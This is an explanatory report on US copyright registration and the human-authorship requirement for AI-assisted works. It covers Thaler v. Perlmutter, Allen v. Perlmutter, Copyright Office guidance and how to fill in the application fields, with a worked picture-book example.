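# US copyright registration as a model for recording human involvement in AI outputs

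## Copyright, registration and provenance records

Copyright registration in the United States is the voluntary recording of a copyright claim with the U.S. Copyright Office, a federal agency within the Library of Congress. An applicant submits a form, a fee and a copy of the work, called the deposit. If an examiner approves the claim, the Office issues a certificate and adds the claim to a public record. The Office receives roughly half a million applications a year. In March 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office (2023) told applicants that they must disclose AI-generated material in their works and briefly explain what a human author contributed. Material is "AI-generated" here if an AI system, rather than a person, determined the particular words, images or sounds. The register of copyright claims is therefore now also a limited record of what people and AI systems each contributed.

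### How copyright arises and why people register

Under section 408 of the Copyright Act, which appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Notice, Deposit, and Registration*, registration "is not a condition of copyright protection". According to the Office's *Copyright Basics*, protection begins automatically when an author fixes an original work, which means capturing it in a medium stable enough for others to perceive or copy it for more than a short time. This covers a poem typed into a phone but not an improvised speech that nobody records. From then on the owner has the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute the work and to perform or display it in public, in most cases until seventy years after the author's death.

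People register mainly because they may one day want to sue. The owner of a US work (broadly, one first published in the United States, or an unpublished one by American authors) cannot sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered or refused the claim. If the work is published, the owner must have registered before the infringement began or within three months of first publication to be eligible for reimbursement of legal fees or for statutory damages, which do not depend on proof of actual loss. If the owner registers before publication or within five years after it, the certificate is prima facie evidence, meaning that a court accepts that the copyright is valid and the facts in the certificate are true unless the other side shows otherwise.

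A registration certificate repeats the information the applicant gave, so the applicant's own account of who wrote what becomes the starting point in court, which is a generous benefit. A person who never expects to sue can ignore registration and still keep the copyright.

### Expression, ideas and originality

Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, images, sounds or arrangement of a work, which lawyers also call its expressive elements. It does not protect ideas, facts, methods, procedures or concepts. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Toolkit* states that applicants may claim their description of an idea but not the idea itself. For example, someone who writes up a new way of baking bread can stop others from copying the text but not from baking the bread.

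Expression must also be original. In the leading case on originality, *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a telephone utility whose white pages had been copied. Rural had refused to license its listings to Feist, which was compiling a directory for eleven service areas. Feist used them anyway, and 1,309 of the 46,878 entries in its directory were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to detect copying. Justice O'Connor explained that a work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. The work need not be novel, so two poets who independently compose the same poem each hold a copyright. Rural's listings lacked even minimal creativity, because nobody creates a subscriber's name or number and the Court thought Rural's selection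 and arrangement of them could hardly have been more obvious.

Some lower courts had protected directories under a "sweat of the brow" theory, which treated copyright as a reward for the labor of collecting. In *Feist*, the Supreme Court rejected that theory. Labor alone does not make someone an author, which is relevant to people who spend hours getting a result from an AI system. The Court also limited protection to the parts of a work that are original to the author, so copyright may cover a page of a book without covering the facts on it. A registration that claims a person's text and excludes AI-generated images separates the parts of a work in the same way.

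### From the camera to the computer

The argument that a machine rather than a person made a work is much older than AI. In January 1882 the New York photographer Napoleon Sarony made a portrait of Oscar Wilde, and the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company put 85,000 copies of it on the market. When Sarony sued, the company replied that the Constitution lets Congress grant copyright only to "authors", and that a photograph has none, since the camera merely transfers to a plate whatever stands in front of it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884). Justice Miller defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin". The portrait owed its origin to Sarony, who had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and drawn out the expression he wanted.

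Sarony won by proving that he had made particular decisions. Miller expressly left open whether an ordinary photograph, made without such choices, would have any protection. He also remarked that copyright, unlike patents, then involved no official examination of originality, which made it more important for a claimant to prove the facts of authorship in court.

Miller found support in an English judgment of the year before, *Nottage v. Jackson*. The owners of a London photographic business had sent an employee to photograph the Australian cricket team and then registered the picture with themselves as authors. The judges held that the author was the man who took the negative, so the owners lost their case because they had named the wrong people. American law today would favor the owners through a legal fiction, the work-made-for-hire rule, under which an employer is "considered the author"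 of what an employee creates as part of the job. The author named on a registration may therefore be a company rather than the person who created the work.

Computers raised the problem again in the 1960s. In his annual report for 1965, Abraham Kaminstein, who headed the U.S. Copyright Office as Register of Copyrights, asked whether a work was basically one of human authorship, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument", or whether a machine had conceived and executed the traditional elements of authorship. By those elements he meant literary, artistic or musical expression, and selection and arrangement. Barbara Ringer, who ran the examining division and later became Register, added that the Office could not reject a work merely because a computer had played a part in it. The Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) still starts from Kaminstein's question.

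Kaminstein's test depends on how a work was made, which an examiner often cannot tell from the finished work. The test has lasted nonetheless. In 1973 the Office wrote into its manual of practice, the Compendium, that it would not register material that did not owe its origin to "a human agent", such as shapes formed by liquid petroleum. In 1974 Congress set up the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works, whose 1978 *Final Report* quotes Kaminstein's question as a likely reason the commission was assigned to study computer-made works. The commissioners concluded that a computer contributes no authorship, comparing it to a camera or a typewriter, an inert instrument that does only what someone directs it to do. The comparison fits present-day image generators poorly, because they settle many details that their users never mentioned.

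In 1997 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a book whose words supposedly came from spiritual beings. It allowed copyright only in the human selection and arrangement of the revelations. In 2018 it rejected a copyright claim made on behalf of a monkey that had taken photographs of itself.

### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture produced by the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built. He titled the picture "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". His application named the Creativity Machine as the author and Thaler as the owner. He wrote "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine" in the space for what the author had created. The Office refused. Thaler twice asked it to reconsider, and each time he confirmed that the picture lacked traditional human authorship and challenged the requirement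 for it. In February 2022 the Office's Review Board, whose decisions are final within the agency, accepted his account of how the picture was made and refused him again.

Thaler then went to federal court and newly argued that he had instructed and directed the machine, so a human was responsible for the work after all. Judge Beryl Howell held in 2023 that he had raised this argument too late. She limited the case to the record Thaler himself had built, which left only the issue of whether copyright could cover a work that a computer had generated autonomously, and she ruled that it could not.

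He appealed, and on March 18, 2025 he lost again. In the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Judge Patricia Millett wrote for a panel of three. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so she looked at what the rest of the statute takes for granted about one:

- Copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so an author must be able to own property.
- It lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and machines do not have lives in that sense.
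- After an author's death, certain rights pass to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren.
- Transferring a copyright takes a signature.
- Unpublished works have protection whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and a machine has neither.
- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, and machines, in the court's view, intend nothing.
- Wherever the Act mentions machines it treats them as tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

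Several of these points are weak alone, as Millett conceded. Many authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century married women wrote copyrighted books even though the law barred them from owning the copyright. Her argument relies on the points taken together, because replacing "author" with "machine" throughout the Act would make it close to nonsense. She also pointed out that the Copyright Office already understood authors to be human before 1976, and the court inferred that Congress accepted that understanding when it used the word again in the 1976 Act.

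Thaler's best counterexample was the corporation, which can count as an author despite having no widow and no natural lifespan. Millett replied that Congress wrote that the employer is "considered the author" of a work made for hire, not that the employer is the author. She read those words as transferring to the employer an authorship that began with a human being. Thaler's fallback argument that the machine was his employee therefore failed too, because there was no human authorship to transfer to him. He also complained that requiring a human author would discourage creative work with AI. The court answered that machines do not respond to economic incentives and that people can still claim what they create with a machine's help, and it left anything further to Congress.

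Thaler asked the Supreme Court to decide whether copyright can cover AI output made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". The justices declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Court, had described the case as narrowly about whether a machine can be an author, with no bearing on works that people create using AI. The refusal leaves the lower court's ruling in place but does not endorse it. *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the justices could still take up the human authorship requirement in a later case.

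The D.C. Circuit left three questions open. It did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, which matters because Congress can amend the statute but cannot amend the Constitution on its own. It also did not decide whether Thaler might have qualified as the author because he built and used the machine, or how much an AI system may contribute before a human author's claim fails. The last question was before a federal court in Colorado, in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, when the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case.

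The ruling is also easy to avoid. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the appeal decision, predicted that it would have little practical effect, since it amounts to nominally treating the person who used the AI as the author. Thaler lost because he named the AI as the author on his application. Another applicant with the same picture could name a human, and the outcome would then depend on what that person said about their part in the work and whether it was true.

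### Three questions about one output

Registration is one way to document the origin of a work. A provenance record is any record of where a file or text came from and how it was made. A simple example is the date and camera model stored in a digital photograph's file.

A process log is a provenance record that a person or program keeps step by step during production. For an AI-assisted article, it might include the prompts (the user's instructions to the system), each output, the edits and the name of whoever approved the final text. Morgan Lewis advises companies to retain prompts and document human involvement to protect their copyright claims, though the same log could serve other purposes.

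Suppose a hospital prints a leaflet about a new medicine that gives the wrong dose. A staff writer had an AI system draft the leaflet and rewrote about half of it, and a department head approved it. The writer created the expression in the half she rewrote, although the law will probably treat the hospital as the author of that half, and the AI system determined the rest. Establishing how the file was produced requires the prompts, the version of the AI system and the order of the edits, which a process log would supply. The department head decided to use the leaflet, and the hospital may have to answer for it regardless of who wrote the sentence with the mistake. In this report, "responsible person" means whoever is answerable for releasing or acting on an output, whether an individual or an organization.

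The dose in the leaflet is information, which copyright does not cover, whoever supplied it. The hospital could therefore register the leaflet accurately, and the record would still contain nothing about the dose that caused the harm.

Section 409 of the Copyright Act shows the same limits. It requires every application to give the names of the claimant and the author, the title, the year of completion, any publication, the basis of ownership, and any earlier works that the new one draws on. The list does not include the steps of production or the person who chose to release the work. A final catch-all lets the Register ask for anything "bearing upon the preparation or identification of the work" or on the existence, ownership or duration of the copyright. The Office used this clause in 2023 as its authority for requiring disclosure of AI-generated material. The word "preparation" leaves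 some room for questions about process, but responsibility for what happens after release is hard to fit under any of the clause's terms.

Registration is still an attractive model for tracing AI outputs back to human decisions because it already exists on a large scale, makes applicants separate their own work from a machine's, and gives them a legal reason to do so. But the form was designed to establish who created the expression. It is unclear whether such a form can also help establish how an output was produced and who answers for its use, when the output may be a diagnosis, a piece of software or an automated payment that nobody would think of registering.

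## Where the Copyright Office draws the line between human and machine

Anyone who registers a work made partly with AI has to know which parts count as human. The U.S. Copyright Office addressed this in a January 2025 report on whether copyright covers the output of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound on request. According to the Office's accompanying notice, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can protect such output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements".

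The important word is "determined". A person may have wanted the picture, paid for the software, spent a weekend on it and preferred the result to fifty others without determining what the picture looks like. The Office sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient" and decides case by case.

Before writing the report, the Office collected more than 10,000 public comments, about half of them on this subject. According to the Office, the vast majority of commenters thought that existing law was adequate and that material generated wholly by AI has no copyright. They disagreed about works with some human contribution, which present most of the practical difficulties. The Office decided that existing law could handle those works too. Its lawyers wrote in *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, a court filing of January 16, 2026, that the Office had granted thousands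 of registrations for works created using AI.

The report is the Copyright Office's interpretation of the Copyright Act, and courts decide for themselves what the Act means. The emphasis has also varied within the government. Patently-O's *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case* (2026) noted that when the Solicitor General asked the Supreme Court not to hear Stephen Thaler's case, the government's account of the human authorship requirement seemed more permissive than the Office's recent registration decisions.

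### AI as an aid

People who use AI to assist their own creative work keep their copyright in it. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists some of the uses the Office accepts: correcting the color in a film, running a recording through Auto-Tune (software that corrects a singer's pitch), brainstorming, and consulting AI output as a reference. In these cases a person supplies the expression, either before using the software, as a singer does when recording a song, or afterward, as a novelist does when writing from a chatbot's plot ideas.

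Other aids are harder to explain this way. The Office also accepts tools that fill the space left by an object removed from a picture, or that show what a person may look like when older. Perkins Coie, another law firm, objected that the Office does not explain why such a tool gives its user any more control than a prompt does. The objection is a good one, because someone who deletes a passer-by from a photograph does not decide what the wall behind looks like; the software generates it. The small amount of generated material is probably a better explanation. A patch of generated wall in a photograph that a person otherwise took is de minimis, the legal term for too small to matter. An applicant need not mention AI-generated material that is de minimis, but has to file a disclaimer for anything more, which is a statement in the application that excludes the material from the claim.

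### Why prompts count as instructions

The Office's most disputed conclusion is that prompts alone do not give the user enough control to be the author of the output, given how generally available systems work. The Office compares a prompt to a patron's instructions to a commissioned artist, which describe what the picture should show but leave the artist to work out how it will look. If a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the system determines the rhyme scheme, the structure and the words of each line.

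Courts had ruled on similar arrangements between people long before. In *S.O.S., Inc. v. Payday, Inc.* (1989), a woman told a team of programmers what her company's software should do and how it should sort data. The Ninth Circuit held that she was not an author because she wrote none of the code. In *M.G.B. Homes, Inc. v. Ameron Homes, Inc.* (1990), a home builder gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings. The court held that he was not an author either.

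A person can still be the author of a work that someone else physically made. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man assembled a series of maps and had a printing firm make a composite from them. The Third Circuit held that he could be the author because he had directed the work in specific detail and left the printer only "simple transcription" to do. The Office likens AI image generators to the programmers in *S.O.S.*, who, unlike the printer, had expressive decisions left to make.

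The Copyright Office's main evidence is that the same prompt can produce different outputs each time it is entered. For example, the documentation for Midjourney, a system that turns text into images, shows twelve images generated from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" (celadon is a pale green ceramic glaze). All twelve show green ceramic pitchers in the shape of an owl, but the pitchers differ in their exact shape, shade of green and eye color. The user supplied the idea of such a pitcher, which copyright does not cover, and Midjourney supplied everything that distinguishes one pitcher from another.

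Twelve different owls are not surprising when the prompt has only three words, so the example proves less than it seems to. The Office also gives examples with longer prompts. One user asked for a white bunny with low ears, a rainbow background and a happy mood. Of the four bunnies generated, several had high ears, one was missing an ear and at least one looked unhappy. Another user described an elderly woman named Raya, a hologram with curly hair, inside a *Star Trek* spaceship. The output showed a generic science-fiction room, a woman who was not elderly, and a viewscreen that was not requested in the part of the prompt the Office quotes.

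Midjourney's advice to users supports the Office here. The company recommended short, simple prompts and warned that the system did not understand grammar or sentence structure as people do. A request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The company also wrote in its documentation that "anything you leave out will be randomized".

According to The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, the Copyright Office thinks that a user who revises a prompt many times before getting a satisfactory image has accepted the system's interpretation rather than authored it. It calls the contrary view "authorship by adoption".

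The Office had already applied this reasoning to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by the artist Kristina Kashtanova. Kashtanova had registered the book without disclosing that the images came from Midjourney. When the Office found out, it began proceedings to cancel the registration. Kashtanova described a process of trial and error with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts", but the Office concluded that Kashtanova was not the author of the resulting images.

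### A person's own work as input

Users can also give an AI system their own drawing, photograph or text to work from. If that work is still perceptible in the output, its author keeps the copyright in the perceptible part. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* gives the Office's reason, drawn from a public comment. A person who starts from a drawing can foresee a limited range of results, whereas a person who starts from words applies them to "an unknown starting point".

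Another Kashtanova work, an image called *Rose Enigma*, is the example for this rule. Kashtanova drew an illustration by hand and fed it to an AI system with text prompts. The output kept the drawing but rendered it realistically. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office AI Report Says Creative Prompting Doesn’t Constitute Authorship* (2025), the application disclaimed any non-human expression, such as the realistic, three-dimensional nose, lips and rosebuds and the light and shadow in the background. The Office registered the image with a note limiting the claim to human work "clearly perceptible in the deposit and separable from the non-human expression".

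In an earlier case, decided in December 2023, the Office's Review Board refused to register *SURYAST*, a picture Ankit Sahni made with an AI painting app called RAGHAV. Sahni gave the app his own photograph of a sunset, chose Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style to imitate, and set a value for how strongly to apply it. The Board found that the app, not Sahni, had determined how the two pictures combined. Sahni and Kashtanova both started from an image of their own, but Kashtanova's registration covers only the original drawing that remains visible in the output, while Sahni sought to register the output itself.

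A viewer can compare the drawing for *Rose Enigma* with the output and see which lines survived, but the "separable" condition is harder to meet for other kinds of work. If someone gives a language model rough notes and gets back a polished essay, a few of the original phrases may survive intact. The rest will be the person's ideas in the model's words, so under the Office's rule the person would own only the surviving phrases.

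### Changes, selection and arrangement

A person may also modify the machine's output. Copyright then covers the changes, if they are creative enough to count as authorship in their own right, but not the underlying material. Under the same rule, a publisher that reissues a novel whose copyright has expired can claim the new introduction and illustrations but not the novel. In the *Zarya* decision, the Office accepted that Kashtanova's edits to individual images "could provide human authorship", and it did not exclude such edits from the new registration.

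The new registration also covered the comic's text, which Kashtanova had written, and the way Kashtanova had selected the images and arranged them with the text in panels on each page. An anthology's editor may similarly own the choice and order of the poems without owning any of them. Someone who copied a whole page of *Zarya* would be copying Kashtanova's work, but in the Office's view someone who reused a single unedited image from it would not.

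The TMCA quotes a larger example from the report, a film with AI-generated special effects or background artwork. Copyright covers the film even if it doesn't cover the effects and artwork on their own. So a person's arrangement can make the whole work protectable while many of its pieces remain free for anyone to use.

The Copyright Office does not count choosing one image from a set as arrangement. Kashtanova put many images into an order visible on the page, but a person who keeps one picture out of four has only approved it. The most prominent dispute over these rules concerns a picture that someone chose this way after several hundred attempts.

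### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

In 2022 Jason Allen won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made with Midjourney. He applied to register it on September 21, naming himself as the sole author and not mentioning AI. The Office knew he had used Midjourney because the picture had already attracted national press coverage, and an examiner asked him for his prompts.

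Allen would not disclose his prompts. He compared doing so to explaining a magic trick, which seems "far less impressive" once people know how it works. Instead, he wrote to the examiner in general terms that the prompts had covered the image's subject, genre, tone, colors, composition, period style and realism.

He gave more detail about the procedure. He had entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned a grid of four images. He picked one, used the "variations" feature to generate four more in a similar style and composition, and then chose one of those. He enlarged it with Midjourney's upscaler, corrected flaws and cosmetic details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

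After looking at both the image Allen had accepted from Midjourney and the final version, the examiner agreed that he had "added new creative authorship". The Office would consider registering the picture if Allen limited his claim to what he had added. He declined, and the Office refused registration on December 13, 2022, according to a timeline by the law firm McBrayer. Allen asked the Office to reconsider twice, and lost in June and September 2023. In the final decision, the Office found that the Midjourney image "remains in substantial form in the final Work", which put it well above the de minimis level. The decision did not consider Gigapixel AI, so it does not settle whether an AI program that sharpens and enlarges a picture is merely an aid.

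The Office's lawyers told the court in January 2026 that Allen "likely could have successfully registered the Work" with a disclaimer, which would have been brief. But the registration would have covered only his alterations, and a competitor who obtained the original Midjourney image could have sold prints of it freely. Allen wanted the copyright in the whole picture and called the disclaimer requirement "troubling".

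Allen sued the Office in federal court in Colorado on September 26, 2024. He moved for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in August 2025, and the Office filed its own motion for summary judgment in January 2026. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* lists William J. Martinez as the judge. McBrayer expected a decision in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still undecided on July 7, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described Allen as asking the court to overturn the refusal.

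### Allen's arguments and the Office's replies

Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. In a passage Mondaq quotes, he points out that, literally, "the camera captures and develops the photograph", yet everyone accepts the photographer as the author. He relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the 1884 case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde.

The Office agrees that an author can use a machine and need not physically make the work. But it replies that Sarony won because of the decisions he made in front of the camera. It also cites *Meshwerks, Inc. v. Toyota Motor Sales U.S.A., Inc.* (2008), in which Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote that a photograph is copyrightable to the extent that it reflects such decisions. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television, Inc.* (2013), the First Circuit held that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback did not cover the pose,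 their clothes, or the church and blue sky behind them.

The camera analogy might have helped Allen more if he had disclosed his prompts. He did not claim to have specified how many figures appear in the picture, what their dresses look like or where the light comes from. Sarony could list his decisions, while Allen mostly named categories of decision. Without the prompts, the Office could not compare the final prompt with the image and had to reason from other people's examples.

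Allen also argues that artists may adopt accidents as their own. He cites *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), which concerned engravings made after old paintings. The court remarked that bad eyesight, or the shock of a clap of thunder, might cause a copyist to depart from the original, and that the copyist could then "adopt it as his and copyright it". The Office answers that such a slip comes from the copyist's own hand. In its view, the passage does not allow people to adopt expression that somebody or something else produced, just as a client does not become the author of an architect's drawings by approving them. Allen came close to conceding this when he wrote that choosing a shell on the beach may not make a person its owner.

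The Office adds that randomness does not by itself prevent registration, but treats it as evidence of how much of the picture came from Midjourney. A painter who flicks a brush also leaves something to chance, but paints the rest of the canvas. The Office argues that with Midjourney, all or nearly all of the expression comes from random visual noise and a machine-learning model.

Romano Law reports that Allen put in more than 100 hours of work. The Office replies that effort has been irrelevant since *Feist*, the telephone directory case, and that his 624 attempts are a sign of how little control he had. An art collector who rejects a painter's first several attempts does not become the painter. But the number alone is weaker evidence than the Office suggests, because a photographer may also take several hundred frames and keep one. The Office makes a stronger point in a footnote to its filing,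 where it notes that nothing in the record indicates that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last one. At each stage he could accept the whole image or reject it and try again.

His remaining complaint is that the Office invented its standard by turning a Register's 1965 "musings" into a legal requirement. The Office says that the Register, Abraham Kaminstein, was restating the existing rule in accessible terms when he asked his question about computers. It cites *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), in which the Supreme Court described an author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". That case was about a commissioned sculpture, so at least this wording was not created for AI.

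Allen has some academic support. On September 3, 2025, Professor Edward Lee filed an amicus brief (a submission by a non-party) on his side, according to Artificial Inventor's *Allen v Perlmutter*. The Office's January 2026 response addresses Allen's own motion but not Lee's brief. Other professors criticized the Office when Thaler's case was before the Supreme Court. IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025) reports that one group called the Office's guidelines unworkable and cited Allen's 600-odd prompts as an example of creative control that the Office had wrongly found insufficient. Bishop (2026), a law professor who supported neither side, told the justices that the Office had misunderstood the law and the technology, and that authors and companies could not tell what they owned.

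The court may decide less than either side's supporters hope. The Office refused to register Allen's picture because it contained more than a de minimis amount of material that he had not authored and would not disclaim. The judge could find that the prompts made Allen the author of some of the picture, perhaps its overall composition, and still uphold the refusal because enough of the remaining detail came from Midjourney. The judge also has to work from the record the Office had in 2023 and defer to its findings of fact. The Office says that if Allen wins, the most he can get is an order that it reconsider his application.

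### Whether better tools would move the line

The Office limited its conclusion about prompts to current technology and described what would change it. It wrote that AI systems might someday give users so much control over how their expression appears in an output that the system's contribution would become "rote or mechanical", in a passage quoted by the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025). The Third Circuit had used the same phrase in the maps case for work an author can leave to a printer. Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* also notes the Office's concession that "further advances" might make prompted output copyrightable.

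The tools have changed since Allen used Midjourney in 2022. The Office acknowledges in its filing that image models released in early 2025 let users edit a picture step by step in plain English, but it considers them irrelevant to the case. With such a model, a user who likes one of the owl pitchers can ask for amber eyes and keep most of the pitcher. This weakens the Office's argument that a user can only accept or reject a whole image.

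Models that follow instructions more closely weaken the Copyright Office's other examples, such as the unwanted cake and the high-eared bunnies. But following instructions closely is not enough to meet the Office's condition. A commissioned painter who follows every instruction perfectly is still the author of the painting, because the instructions leave so much of it open. The twelve different owls make it easy to see that the user did not choose the details. A system that returned the same owl every time would not meet the condition either, because the user still would not have chosen that owl's details.

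The hardest obstacle is the detail that the user never mentions. In its 2026 filing, the Office argues that a written description of a complex image, however long, "will inevitably fail to describe important elements". Because this is a claim about language, better software would not change it. If it is correct, no image model could satisfy the Office with a single written prompt, and the 2025 report is less open to future technology than it appears. More capable models may even be further from meeting the condition, since a model that fills in omitted details well gives its user less reason to specify them.

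Image models in 2026 therefore do not meet the condition when someone types a description and accepts the result. Long editing sessions are less clear. If a user gives the model forty successive instructions about the owl's eyes, the curve of the handle, the direction of the light and the cloth on the table, that user has made many of the same kinds of decisions as Sarony. The Office could reply that "amber eyes" is still an idea and that the model produced the particular eyes, but Sarony did not weave the draperies he chose for Wilde's portrait either. The 2025 report treats a person's creative modifications of AI output as protectable, but it is unclear whether a modification counts as the person's own when the person only asked for it. That question is likely to matter more to today's users than the one about Allen's 624 prompts.

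For text, the line depends on what the model is asked to do. A language model that corrects the spelling in someone's letter makes only mechanical changes, and the letter remains the writer's. The same model, asked to draft a letter from a one-line request, supplies nearly all the words. A prompt that determined every word of an essay would have to contain the essay, so the copyright would already be in the prompt. Many cases fall in between, such as a user who dictates the argument paragraph by paragraph and rejects sentences until they sound right. Under the Office's rule, this person holds the copyright in the sentences they wrote or rewrote and in any creative arrangement of the whole, but not in the sentences they only approved.

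To tell which side of the line their work falls on, applicants therefore need to know how they used the software, not just which software they used.

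## What the registration form records

An applicant can disclose the use of AI to the U.S. Copyright Office in fewer than ten words. Before March 2023, applicants disclosed it haphazardly. Some named an AI system as the author or co-author, some left a note for the examiner, and some mentioned the software only in the work's title or acknowledgments. That month, the Office issued guidance on which fields to use. In June, two of its officials, Robert Kasunic and Erik Bertin, went through sample applications in an online presentation. The transcript, *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), shows how brief an answer the Office will accept.

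Applicants register AI-assisted works with the existing online Standard Application, because the Office's other forms have no fields for excluding AI-generated material from a claim. The Single Application, for instance, is open only to works created entirely by one individual. Somebody had suggested a special form for AI at an earlier listening session, but Bertin said the Office saw no need for it. Copyright Alliance's *Three Takeaways When Registering Your Copyright in an AI-Assisted Work* presumes that the group options, for registering several works at once, are closed to AI-assisted works for the same reason that most other forms are: they have no fields for excluding AI-generated material. In February 2026 the Office announced a new group option for two to twenty published artworks from the same year. If the Alliance's reading also applies to that option, an illustrator who uses AI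 may have to file a separate application for each picture.

The 2023 instructions may soon change. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that the Office planned to issue more guidance on disclaimers later that year, including a supplement to those instructions (*Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, 2026).

### The fields

The applicant names the author on the Authors screen. The Office tells applicants not to list an AI system, or the company that provides it, as an author or co-author simply because they used it. Canada has been more permissive. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Generative AI and Creativity* (2024) reports that Ankit Sahni registered the sunset picture *SURYAST* there in 2021 and listed the RAGHAV painting app as co-author. The US Office later refused to register the picture.

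The same screen has a field called "Author Created", where the applicant states what the human author contributed. For most works this means ticking a box such as "text" or "2D artwork". Applicants can enter anything the boxes do not cover in a space marked "Other". Bertin's example was a novel in letters between a person and an AI system. The novel's author had generated the AI system's letters and edited some of them. The author could tick "text" for his own writing and add "revisions and modifications to AI generated text". Someone who has creatively arranged human and AI-generated material can claim the selection, coordination and arrangement, with a short description of both kinds of material.

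The applicant disclaims AI-generated material on the next relevant screen, Limitation of Claim, by ticking a box or writing a few words under "Material Excluded" on the left. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), a law firm, gives "Some AI generated artwork" as an example of a sufficient entry. On the right, under "New Material Included", the applicant states what the claim covers, which largely repeats "Author Created". Completing only one side produces an error message. The "Other" spaces hold up to 1,800 characters, roughly 300 words, but Bertin said several times that the Office wanted only a brief, general statement.

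The screen where the applicant certifies the application has an optional "Note to CO" (Copyright Office) field. The applicant can use it to give the examiner details that do not fit elsewhere.

Applicants who do not know how to fill in these fields may simply state that the work contains AI-generated material. The examiner then contacts them and works out what to exclude, and sometimes tells them they need not exclude anything. The Copyright Alliance warns that this correspondence lengthens the wait for a certificate.

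### When applicants must exclude AI-generated material

Applicants have to list AI-generated material under "Material Excluded" only if it is more than de minimis. Kasunic's test was whether the material, standing alone, would be creative enough for copyright if a person had made it. Bertin gave the example of a picture of a car and a deer in a forest. If he had drawn the car and the deer and AI had generated the forest, he would have to disclose the forest, because a person who drew it could certainly claim copyright in it. If he had drawn everything and used AI only to sharpen the image or turn the background from green to blue, he could leave the Limitation of Claim screen blank.

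Whether applicants must disclose AI use depends less on how much work the software does than on whether its output would be copyrightable if a person had made it. In another of the U.S. Copyright Office's examples, television producers use AI to blur faces and license plates in an episode of a reality show. They don't have to disclose this, because a blur would not count as a copyrightable contribution even if a person had made it. A children's author who gets stuck six or seven times, and each time has AI supply two rhyming lines, must disclaim those lines, even though they total only about a dozen. Names, titles and short phrases, like the blurs, do not count as copyrightable contributions. When an audience member asked for an exact threshold, Kasunic replied that there was no numerical rule for words, pixels or musical notes.

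Because copyright requires so little creativity, most generated pictures and paragraphs will exceed the de minimis level. But the test applies only to material in the finished work. One sample applicant asked an AI system for plot points and dialogue but included none of the generated text in her novel, so she had nothing to disclose. Kasunic said that a high-level storyline from AI also needs no disclosure, because it counts only as an idea. A novel's whole plot could therefore come from a language model without the register showing it.

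### A picture book, field by field

Suppose Maria Lopez writes a picture book about a lighthouse keeper's cat. She generates twelve illustrations by typing prompts into an image generator. She dislikes the one on page 9, so she prints it and repaints part of it by hand, giving the cat a different face and replacing the calm sea with a storm. Her application might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
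|---|---|
| Author | Maria Lopez |
| Author Created | Box for text ticked; under "Other": "hand-painted changes to one AI-generated illustration" |
| Material Excluded | Under "Other": "artwork generated by artificial intelligence" |
| New Material Included | Box for text ticked; under "Other": "hand-painted changes to one AI-generated illustration" |
| Note to CO (optional) | "Page 9 is an AI-generated picture that I partly repainted." |

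She would submit the complete book as the deposit. It can include the generated pictures even though her disclaimer excludes them from the claim.

The registration would cover Lopez's text and what she painted on page 9, provided her changes are creative enough. A new storm is probably creative enough. The registration would not cover the other eleven pictures or the parts of page 9 she left as the image generator made them. She might also claim the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, as Kristina Kashtanova did for *Zarya of the Dawn*. That claim would be weak if each picture sits above the sentence it illustrates, because such an obvious layout may lack even minimal creativity.

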